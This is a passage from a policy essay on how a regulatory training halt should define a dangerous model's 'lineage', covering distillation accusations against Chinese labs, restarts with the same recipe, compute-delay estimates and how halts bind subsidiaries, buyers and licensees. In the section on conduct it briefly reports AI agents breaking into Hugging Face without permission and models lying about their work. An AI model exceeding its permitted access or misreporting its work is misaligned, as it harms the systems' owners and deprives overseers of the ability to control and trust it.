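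The alleged volumes then grew. In a letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, Lawfare reported. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers distillation among other misuse, puts the figure for Alibaba at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives a figure of 23 million for Moonshot over the same months. It also reports an allegation that another company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. If that is true, a company can train on a model's outputs without having an account with its developer.

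On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI described a campaign that began on 1 July and used special prompts to expose its models' hidden reasoning. The article suggests that this may have helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K3. But Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so the burst of requests that OpenAI singled out, on 24 and 25 July, came too late to contribute.

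*The Information*, a technology news site, reported in October that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek model had benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that *The Information*'s report relies largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has independently published server logs or training data to support it.

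Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when China's *Global Times* covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used way of compressing models and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. In September three American security agencies jointly warned of "industrial-scale" distillation (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). China's commerce ministry replied that the charge was groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Some researchers outside the dispute also objected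 that there was no evidence of distillation in K3's case (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The accusers hold the account records and have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for tighter export controls on chips. Their figures measure only what somebody asked, not which answers went into a training run or how much the resulting model improved. Even so, the ministry concedes in its defence that models commonly learn from one another, which is the point that matters most for a halt.

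A training halt normally leaves M on sale. M's own developer would have to stop distilling it, but rivals could continue through ordinary or fraudulent accounts. If Astra had been the trigger model and the October report is accurate, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a student of the halted model, but the halt could not apply to it. Descent can then continue through weights. Cursor built its Composer models on an openly released Kimi model, and developers who build on an open model also get whatever it learned from a teacher.

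The halt can at least require the developer to protect M's outputs. Anthropic claims that its newer safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. A cut of that size would still leave 1.5 million to 15 million of 151 million exchanges, far more than the 11,000 answers in the letter-counting experiment.

### Which outputs should count

The simplest rule would cover every model trained on any output of M, but it would be nearly impossible to obey once M had been on sale for a few months. Customers post M's answers on websites and in code repositories, and developers gather that text for pre-training. If a new model were trained on 15 trillion tokens and M had generated 15 million of them, the rule would apply even though M's share was only one token in a million. The developer might have no way of knowing that the data included M's output, as the European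 Commission accepts in its guidelines.

The rule would also cover models that pose no danger, such as a small spam filter that learned from M's labels. Worse, it would cover filters that the developer trains on M's most dangerous answers to block such answers. A workable definition must limit which outputs count. The table applies four possible limits to cases 6 and 7.

| Limit | Case 6: small student of M | Case 7: M wrote 20% of the data | Main weakness |
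|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: M's text exceeds a set amount or share | Covered | Covered if the limit is below 20% | A few hundred good examples can be enough |
| Purpose: the developer chose M's outputs as training material | Covered | Covered | Depends on honest records |
| Date: M produced the outputs after a set day | Depends on the day | Depends on the day | Developers can stockpile outputs beforehand |
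| Measured gain: M's outputs raised the dangerous ability | Covered if a control does worse | Hard to apply, because the control is another huge run | The result comes after training |

The number of examples is a poor measure of their effect, so any fixed threshold would be too high for some methods and too low for others. LIMO-v2, one of the students that Liu and colleagues examined, learned from only 800 examples. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. But when the French-speaking student of Dubiński and colleagues learned from written text without the teacher's probabilities, it needed about 3.4 million examples before it showed the behaviour.

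A test based on the developer's purpose comes closer to suiting a halt. OpenAI's terms already use one, according to IBTimes UK, generally forbidding customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A halt should cover a new model if its developer trained it on material that the developer knew, or could easily have found out, came from M. This test covers transcripts from a data vendor but excludes stray sentences on the web, and it doesn't depend on the developer's plans for the new model, which can change.

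A cutoff date works best as an exemption. M cannot have produced any text before its first checkpoint existed, so a developer that uses only data collected before then does not need to prove that the data excludes M's outputs. The trigger date would be a poor cutoff, because M could already have been producing training data for months.

Measured gain comes closest to the actual danger:

gain = score of the student trained on M's outputs − score of a control.

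The control should be an identical student that learns from another model's answers to the same prompts, as in the letter-counting experiment, where the gain was 17.5 points (44.1 − 26.6). This is affordable for a small student, but for a frontier pre-training run it would mean paying for the run twice. A developer could try smaller versions first, but some abilities appear only at full size.

These limits work better together. A model should join the lineage if the developer knowingly used M's outputs, including grades and tasks, to train it, but older data should be exempt. A test of the student's ability can then determine whether it leaves the lineage. A control can show whether M was responsible for that ability, but a student that crosses the trigger becomes a trigger model itself, whichever model taught it.

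### M as a worker

Developers already use their models to build the next ones. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

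Supporters of a pause argue that progress accelerates when models help build their successors. A stronger model does more of the work on the next one, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous ability could take less time than the fifth before it. On that view, a halt that lets M work on other models achieves little. Faster coding does not shorten every step, since chip speed still limits how quickly a large training run can finish, but the argument is serious for any model that can do research.

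A model isn't M's descendant merely because M worked on it. If M writes a program that loads training data, and the developer later uses it to train a new model, the new model learns nothing about weapons from M. At a company where one model writes most of the code, a rule that counted such work as descent would soon cover every training run, turning a halt on one lineage into a halt on the whole developer. The rule would also keep applying after the reason for it was gone, because useful code stays in use for years.

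Limiting M's use is simpler. During the halt, the developer would not let M write training code, design or run experiments, or select data for any training run, inside the lineage or outside it. People and weaker models could do this work instead, so runs not covered by the halt could continue, though more slowly. The developer runs M on computers it controls, so it can withdraw access without tracing what M has worked on. This limit matters most when the trigger is an ability to automate AI research, because the danger then comes from M's work. It would not stop the developer from using a rival's equally capable model or undo M's earlier discoveries, which are already part of the recipe.

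### Cases 6 and 7

The halt should cover the small student in case 6 by default, even though it has none of M's weights. M is its teacher, the developer deliberately chose the training data, and the evidence from R1's students suggests that reasoning skill can survive a large reduction in size. The same default should apply to any student of a covered student. Otherwise the developer could train a throwaway model on M's outputs and use it as the teacher instead.

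Small student models also take little compute to test. Testers can fine-tune one on the dangerous subject, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean, and release it if the ability doesn't appear. Many narrow products, such as translation models, should pass within days.

Case 7 is harder, because four-fifths of the data did not come from M and stopping a large pre-training run wastes a lot of money. The halt should still cover the run at first, since the developer knowingly used M's writing on a large scale. But it should stop applying if the developer restarts the run without M's text on the dangerous subject and closely related skills. The rest of M's text could stay, because the new model started from random weights, and in the experiments so far, unrelated data carried little or nothing between models with different starting points. Most of those models were small, so testers should also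 check the new model at intervals during pre-training.

How much the developer would lose depends on what triggered the halt. If M can help make a biological weapon, the text to remove may be a small part of what M wrote. If M can break into computer systems, the text to remove would include much of the code M wrote, and the developer might do better to replace M's whole contribution.

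## Starting again from new weights with the same recipe

A developer can obey a halt on M's weights and outputs by deleting every checkpoint, setting aside everything M wrote and training a new model from random weights. The developer loses the result of 4×10^26 operations but keeps everything it needs to repeat them. It also now knows that this recipe leads to the dangerous ability.

### What the developer keeps

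The developer has much of the recipe in files. These files include the training data, already cleaned and mixed in the right proportions, and the code that spreads training over thousands of chips. They also include the settings, such as how far the weights may move at each step, and the post-training environments with their tasks and scoring programs.

A developer that starts again also has a record of what didn't work. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company's researchers built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens. They ran more than 100 ablations, which are small training runs that each change one thing to see whether it helps. They then had to restart the main run after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at full scale. Anyone repeating the project with their notes could skip most of the ablations and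 avoid the restart.

Some of this knowledge doesn't show up in the finished code. For example, Hugging Face warns that scientific papers can make smaller models worse, even though they look like ideal training data. A researcher who knows this leaves such papers out.

A few people can also hold the knowledge needed to train a model. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3, though post-training would need a few more. M is a much larger project, but the developer still employs the people who built it, and those who leave take their knowledge with them.

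### How closely a second run matches the first

A restart uses different initial weights and usually a different data order, so it will not reproduce M exactly. For the halt, the only thing that matters is whether the new model has the same abilities as M.

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the ten runs at the largest size, which became unstable during training. The runs agreed less closely on individual answers, so two models with similar overall accuracy can get different questions right. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

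Results for larger models are similar. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. At the end of training, the models averaged 70.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, about 15% of the average. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-weight model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests.

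*Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports large differences in test accuracy among eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data was fixed. HellaSwag scores were again fairly stable, so the choice of test probably explains some of the disagreement between studies.

An average score can also hide the fact that some training runs produce an ability and others don't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-weight model with random numbers, then trained it further on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. They did this 80 times. The resulting models fell into two groups, one of which never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero. A model three times the size learned the format consistently from the same mixture.

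*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in pre-training, using the *PolyPythias* models. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared suddenly and at a different point in each run, though earlier on average in larger models.

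Results also vary between post-training runs that use the same recipe. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the estimated performance ceilings of three reinforcement learning runs with one recipe agreed to within 0.02. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe and found that scores varied between runs by about twice the 3.4 points expected from the choice of test questions.

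All these models are tiny compared with M. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, each of the 7-billion-weight models took about 9×10^21 operations to train, and M's pre-training took more than 30,000 times as many. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that training several large models is too expensive for most developers, which is probably why there is so little evidence from frontier runs. The small models show that general ability is usually repeatable and that abilities become more reliable with size, but they cannot show how reliably a frontier model acquires a particular weapon-making skill.

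M may also be a borderline case. If testers examined it often, it had probably only just crossed the trigger, where luck matters most. Suppose that before M was trained, every probability that its recipe would produce the ability seemed equally likely. After one success, the next run has a 2/3 chance of succeeding, and there is a 5/6 chance that at least one of the next two does. These figures are only a rough guide, but the developer can improve its chances by training for longer. A restart is therefore more likely than not to bring the ability back.

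### The delay that a weights-only halt buys

If the halt covers only M's weights, the developer has to repeat the training. The time this takes is

time = operations / (chips × speed × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice. With 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and 40% utilisation, M's pre-training takes

3×10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

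AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections for the AI industry, also assumes 40%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 15% to 35% for pre-training at two Chinese companies, whose chips have slower memory and connections. At 15%, M's pre-training would take about 231 days.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20%. At 10%, M's reinforcement learning would take longer than its pre-training, although it uses only a third as many operations (1×10^26).

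| Chips | Pre-training at 40% | Reinforcement learning at 10% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 87 days | 116 days | 203 days |
| 250,000 | 35 days | 46 days | 81 days |
| 400,000 | 22 days | 29 days | 51 days |

A month of testing would bring these totals to between roughly three and eight months. A leading developer could supply the larger numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from power capacity that OpenAI's data centres provide computing equivalent to roughly 1.7 million chips, though much of that serves customers and experiments. But extra chips help less when each practice task takes hours, because training has to wait for the model to finish its attempts.

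The delay could even be close to zero, because a halt on M's weights would not stop other runs that had already started. A developer that expected M to cross the trigger could start a second run from different random weights before testing M. It may also already be pre-training its next base model with an improved version of the same recipe.

The cost is unlikely to deter a large company. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. Repeating M's training takes about 490 million chip-hours under the assumptions in the table, so it would cost $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A restart would use 1.5% to 3% of that.

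A restart also costs much less than developing M did, because it repeats only the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, the ones that produced released models, accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

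Some of the research was for other models, so these figures don't mean that M cost ten times as much as its final run. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of the operations is probably smaller than their share of the spending. The split can be quite different in a smaller project. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 chip-hours, 63% of the total, and ablations and debugging took the remaining 161,280. This may be partly because Hugging Face already had a working recipe from its previous model.

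A halt that covers only weights therefore delays a well-equipped developer by a few months at most. That may be long enough to warn other companies or fix a security flaw, but it is too short if the halt is meant to last until somebody can show that the ability is safe to have.

### Forbidding reuse of the recipe

The most direct remedy is to forbid the developer from using M's recipe again, but someone would first have to separate that recipe from common knowledge. Developers borrow heavily from one another and from their own earlier work. According to Hugging Face, Moonshot started from DeepSeek-V3's design for Kimi K2, and Meta started from Llama 2's design for Llama 3. If the rule covered everything that went into M, the developer could hardly train any model. Even a translation model would be forbidden if it used the same code to load its data.

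A narrower rule could exempt any part of the recipe that was public before M crossed the trigger, or that the developer had used in earlier models that stayed below the trigger. The rule would then cover only the changes that were new in M, such as a particular set of training tasks. The cutoff date is essential because without it the developer could exempt the recipe by publishing it, which would spread the danger.

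If M was simply a larger version of its predecessor, the rule would exempt every part of the recipe except the amount of computation, and the developer could lawfully repeat the whole run. A recipe rule works best when a specific new method produced the ability, but the developer may not know which method did.

Rules about files are easier to enforce than rules about knowledge. An inspector can compare lists of data sources, code and practice tasks, but can't tell whether a researcher chose a setting because of M or would have chosen it anyway, and can't stop someone from remembering which experiments failed.

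### Forbidding runs that would reach the trigger

A rule can avoid defining the recipe by forbidding any run that the developer expects to cross the trigger. This targets the danger directly, but it depends on a forecast made before training starts.

Developers already forecast a model's performance by training smaller models and extrapolating. Heineman and colleagues tested this method on a model with 13 billion weights and found errors of around 2% to 3% on several standard tests. But they also cite tests on which models score no better than chance until they reach a large scale, so small models are little help in predicting those scores. Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast should give both the probability that a model will acquire an ability and its expected score if it does. A regulator could then forbid runs with, say, more than a 10% chance of crossing the trigger.

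The developer would supply most of the evidence for its own forecast. Because small trial runs can succeed or fail by chance, it could do several and submit one that failed. The regulator would need the results of every trial run, including those the developer abandoned.

Like Anthropic's old rule on comparable capabilities, this rule would stop unrelated runs, but unlike that rule, it depends on a prediction, which could be wrong. The outcome of a restart is unusually easy to predict, though, because M was a full-scale trial of the recipe. The regulator can presume that a second run of the same size will cross the trigger unless the developer makes a significant change.

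### Requiring a clean-room restart

Software companies have long used clean rooms to avoid copying a rival's code. One group describes what the program does, and a second group, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. A halt could similarly allow the developer to train a replacement for M if the people doing the work had no access to M's recipe.

Finding enough people might be possible, since the core of a pre-training team can be small. Keeping them isolated would be much harder. At most companies they would share code, managers and a canteen with the people who built M. They would also use AI coding assistants that may have worked on M's code and might suggest a setting from it. A colleague could reveal the result of a year of experiments by saying which data to try first, and an inspector would find no record of the conversation.

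Even perfect isolation could not hide that M worked. Denain and Wu point out that a company can catch up faster just by learning that something is possible, because it can then concentrate its effort.

The larger problem with clean rooms is that building a model independently doesn't make it less dangerous. Independent work is a defence in a copyright dispute because the complaint is about copying. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its builders copied M or worked everything out themselves. A clean room does slow the developer down by making it repeat experiments, which cost far more than the final training run at a company like OpenAI, but that is no reason to exempt the finished model from the halt.

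### Ability or conduct

So far the reason for the halt has been an ability, and a restart is dangerous because it will probably reproduce that ability. The reason could instead be conduct, as when a model has acceptable abilities but lies about its work or ignores limits on its access. If those habits arose in post-training, the base model may not have them, and going back to it could fix the problem. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model makes sense on this view. A restart from random weights also removes any fault that arose in pre-training.

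But repeating the same training may recreate the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless example, a series of models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that accidentally rewarded mentions of such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and the habit then spread to other personalities.

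OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model had the habit too, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI explained that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. The episode shows that moving to a new model doesn't fix a habit while its cause is still in the training process, but not whether the habit reached GPT-5.5 through reused outputs, the reward signal or shared weights.

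A halt for bad conduct should therefore cover every run that uses the suspected reward, data or environment, whatever weights it starts from. The developer should have to find the cause, remove it and show in repeated trials that the conduct is gone. If a faulty recipe produces the conduct in a third of runs, there is about a 30% chance that three trials will all miss it, but less than a 2% chance that ten will. Short post-training runs on a small model use little enough compute to repeat ten times, though they would miss a fault that appears only in large models.

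The developer will usually prefer to classify a problem as conduct, because that lets it resume work sooner. Often a problem involves both conduct and ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they had the skill to do so and used it without permission. Better training might correct the conduct, but anyone with the weights could still misuse the skill. If a model can do the dangerous thing when someone deliberately trains or instructs it to, the halt should treat the cause as an ability, even if bad conduct revealed it.

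### Cases 8 and 9

In case 8 the developer restarts with M's recipe and none of M's outputs. M crossed a capability trigger, so the halt should cover the restart by default. The recipe links the two models, but the regulator doesn't have to define every part of it. It is enough that the same developer plans a run with largely the same data and training tasks, at a scale that has already produced the capability.

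The developer should have two ways to proceed. It could change the part of the recipe that supplied the ability, such as by removing the relevant biology from the training data, and let testers examine the new model at intervals. This may be the best way to build a safe replacement for M, and a flat ban on restarts would prevent it. As in case 7, removing the cause would be much harder if the halt were triggered by an ability to break into computers.

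The developer could also keep the restart small. M's saved checkpoints show roughly how much training the ability required. If the checkpoint at 1.8×10^26 operations stays below the trigger even after deliberate training in the dangerous skill, a restart limited to half that many operations in total should be fairly safe. The margin is needed because abilities appear at different points in different runs, and because a short run that finishes its planned schedule may produce a more capable model than a long run interrupted at the same point.

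The halt should not cover the smaller model of a different design in case 9. It has none of M's weights or outputs, and M is weak evidence of what it will be able to do. Smaller models also tend to acquire abilities later and less reliably. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a large mixture-of-experts model outperformed a dense model with 8 billion weights after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and it had a much higher performance ceiling.

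"Smaller" has to refer to training computation as well as the number of weights, because a developer can partly make up for a smaller network by training it for longer. If the new model reuses M's data and practice tasks and its planned training approaches M's 4×10^26 operations, the regulator should treat it as a restart even if its design has changed. Below that level, the developer's ordinary capability tests should be enough.

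## Companies, licences and departing staff: whom the halt binds

A lineage definition describes models and training runs, but a halt is an order to people and companies. If the halt binds only the company that trained M, that company could move the work to a subsidiary, sell the project or license the weights to another firm. Its researchers could also leave and build something similar elsewhere. Rules can prevent each of these, but they will also restrict some people who have done nothing wrong.

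Whom the halt binds depends on its legal form. A company's own promise binds only that company. A court order mostly binds the parties to a lawsuit, while a statute can bind everyone in the country who holds M's weights. Binding an extra company does less damage under a lineage-bound halt than under a general one, because the company can still train models outside the lineage.

### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

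The simplest rule treats a company as part of the developer if the developer owns enough of it. American sanctions law works this way. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and companies under sanctions, whom it calls blocked persons. Under its 50% rule, the freeze extends to any company in which blocked persons own half or more, directly or through other companies. OFAC adds their stakes together, so the freeze covers a company if two blocked persons own 25% each.

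The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, issued in September 2025, uses the same test for exports. It would extend the restrictions on companies on the department's Entity List, and on some other lists, to foreign companies in which they own at least half. Without the rule, listed companies could do business through unlisted affiliates, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent explains in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of another company. The rule covers that company because the two stakes add up to 50%.

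The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 under a trade truce with China, which in return suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. On 5 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The department has not repealed the rule and can reinstate it without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

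In a halt, adding up stakes would matter when several companies in the developer's group hold shares in the same venture. Suppose the developer owns 30% of a joint venture and its parent company owns 20%. Their combined 50% would bar the venture from training anything in M's lineage, but the partner that owns the other half could go on training its own models. If two developers under separate halts own a joint venture, the venture should obey both halts. Similarly, under the Affiliates Rule, the strictest licence requirements of any listed owner apply, even if that owner has the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

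Ownership rules burden exporters, who have to investigate their customers. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. Thomson Reuters reports an official estimate that suspending the rule for a year would save about 245 licence applications. The estimate excludes the work of checking ownership. A halt would need much less checking because it concerns one developer, and a regulator can require that developer to list every company in which its group has a stake.

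A developer could avoid a 50% ownership rule by owning 49% of a company. The Affiliates Rule doesn't automatically cover a company that a listed party controls only through board seats or management rights. It also exempts all American companies, which a halt on an American developer could not do.

SpaceX and Cursor show how closely two companies can work together before either owns the other. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with the AI company xAI in February, announced a $10 billion collaboration with Cursor and an option to buy it for $60 billion, according to the investor Tunguz. When SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June, it said the two had been jointly training a model "for the past few months", Fortune (2026) reported. The purchase was completed in August, according to Shah and Kalia (2026). Until then, a 50% test would have treated the two as unconnected. If SpaceX had been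 under a halt, Cursor could have continued the joint run in its own name.

A control test depends instead on who can direct a company's decisions. It can cover a 49% stake that comes with the right to appoint the board, but companies find it harder to predict. The law firm Davis Polk says OFAC's 50% rule deliberately favoured clarity over the widest possible reach. Davis Polk objects that OFAC has begun to consider influence as well as ownership, and that some firms paid penalties or settlements after relying on legal advice based on the published rule. Investors, cloud suppliers and large customers have some influence over an AI developer, so a vague control test could bind companies that had no part in M.

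Regulators can also look at the company at the top of the group. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or other named countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company can't escape this test by opening a subsidiary in a third country, but the test is less useful for a joint venture with no single parent.

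The table applies the three tests to four companies that might take over a run.

| Company | Combined ownership of 50% | Control | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary that the developer owns outright | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A joint venture in which the developer's group owns 50% but the partner makes the decisions | Covered | Free | Unclear |
| A company in which the developer owns 40% and appoints most of the board | Free | Covered | Probably covered |
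| A training partner that the developer has an option to buy | Free | Probably free | Free |

A halt should cover any company that meets either the ownership test or the control test. Neither test reliably covers the training partner, but a rule about what the developer supplies would cover it. During the halt, the developer could not give any outside company M's weights, training data from M or the unpublished parts of M's recipe, and it would have to leave any joint training run that uses them. This rule binds the developer, so nobody has to prove who controls the partner. But it would disrupt ordinary collaboration, and outside safety researchers would need an exception.

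### Sales and reorganisations

The developer could also sell the project to a company in which it has no stake. If investors buy the developer's shares, the halt still binds the developer because it is the same company. If the developer sells only its assets, such as M's weights, data and code, the buyer does not take on the seller's liabilities under the usual American rule.

The U.S. Supreme Court lists three exceptions in *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973). The buyer is liable if it agrees to take on the obligations, if it is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the parties made the deal to escape liability. Courts usually find a mere continuation when the same people own and run both companies. A halt that relied on these exceptions would therefore not cover a genuine sale to an unrelated buyer.

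A court can punish someone for disobeying an order only if the order binds that person. In federal courts, Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, determines whom an injunction binds. It covers the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. Each must have received actual notice of the order. Florida's motion against OpenAI is in a state court, but the state has a similar rule.

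Rule 65 also requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. An order that barred work on "M's lineage" without defining the term would probably be too vague. The judge would have to define lineage in the order itself and could not refer to a regulator's guidelines instead.

People who draft orders often add the words "successors and assigns" to catch later owners. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on these words in *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945). The Board, which enforces American labour law, had ordered a company and its successors and assigns to stop unfair labour practices, and the company wanted the last three words removed. By six votes to three, the Court let them stand but held that they could not extend the order beyond what Rule 65 allows. An order binds a successor that helps the original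 company evade it, or that is only a disguised continuation of that company, but not people who act independently. The dissenting judges thought the words would frighten off buyers who could lawfully acquire the business.

Active concert doesn't require a wish to break the order. In *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* (2015), a federal court in New York considered a company whose services helped the operators of a music website violate an injunction. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, it was enough that the company knew of the injunction and directly assisted the violation, even if its service was automated. On that reasoning, a cloud company that knowingly rents chips to the developer for a forbidden run would also violate the order.

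*Golden State* made it easier to hold a buyer responsible. A bottling company had fired a driver, Kenneth Baker, for union activity, and the Board had ordered it to take him back and pay his lost wages. The company then sold the business to All American Beverages, which kept the same operations, staff and supervisors. All American made the purchase conditional on keeping the manager who had fired Baker. The Court unanimously held that a good-faith buyer can be bound if it knows of the unremedied wrong and continues the business, provided it first has a hearing. It added that the buyer can protect itself by paying a lower price or having the seller agree to cover the cost.

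The decision only partly supports a halt. The Board told All American to reinstate and pay Baker, but did not order it to refrain from future unfair practices, because it had committed none. A training halt mostly governs future conduct. The Supreme Court also relied on a broader principle that may fit better: someone who acquires property that is the subject of a lawsuit is bound by the later judgment, even if they didn't know about the lawsuit. A court might apply this to a buyer of M's weights if the weights themselves were the subject of the case. Even then, the outcome could depend on the details of the sale. In *ADT LLC v. Northstar Alarm Services, LLC*, a federal appeals court noted that whether two companies are connected closely enough for an order against one to bind the other is a question of fact.

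Legislators can avoid this uncertainty by making the duty follow M's weights and unpublished recipe to whoever acquires them. The buyer's motive would then not matter. The main drawback is that M would sell for less, which could hurt a developer in financial trouble. A large buyer might also struggle to keep M's recipe separate from its own. If its engineers copied M's training tasks into their next project, the halt could cover that project too, so some buyers would want the developer's computers and staff but not M's weights and recipe.

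Some sales are shams. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes an oligarch who moved his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. It also describes a company under sanctions for drug trafficking that reincorporated under a new name, with new owners on paper, and carried on as before. The warning signs include an unusual price, a buyer with no experience in the business, an old owner who stays involved, and a transfer shortly before or after the sanctions began.

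Davis Polk objects that many of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, honest owners also sell quickly when sanctions arrive. A halt could reduce this problem by relying on facts that are easier to check. The regulator could presume a sale is a sham if it took place within six months of the trigger test and the developer kept an option to buy the project back, a share of its revenue or access to the resulting model. The buyer could try to prove otherwise, and should be able to ask for a ruling before completing the purchase, much as the Court in *Regal Knitwear* expected parties in doubt to ask for clarification.

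### Licences and hosted access

A developer that licenses M's weights gives the customer a copy. With hosted access, the customer sends requests to M, but the weights stay on computers that the developer or its contractor runs. If the developer releases the weights openly, anyone can download them. A halt can easily stop training through hosted access, but it is harder to enforce on licensed copies and can prevent little training on openly released weights.

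Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. This training runs on the developer's own computers, so the halt can forbid it without binding the customer. Customers can still send the model ordinary requests, but they must not train other models on its answers if a statute extends that part of the lineage rule to them.

A developer can also end a customer's access, but contracts may delay this. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and it chose to give the longest notice the contract provided. It also refused to supply future models. But software developers can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s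 Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). A halt on training should override notice periods, and it should apply to what a customer does with M, whichever account the customer uses.

A licensee with its own copy of M can train it without further help from the developer. A rule like SB 1047's, which covered only copies that the developer controlled, would not stop the licensee from doing so. The halt should instead bind everyone within the country's jurisdiction who holds M's weights, as soon as they receive notice. Every licence should also require the customer to stop training when a halt begins.

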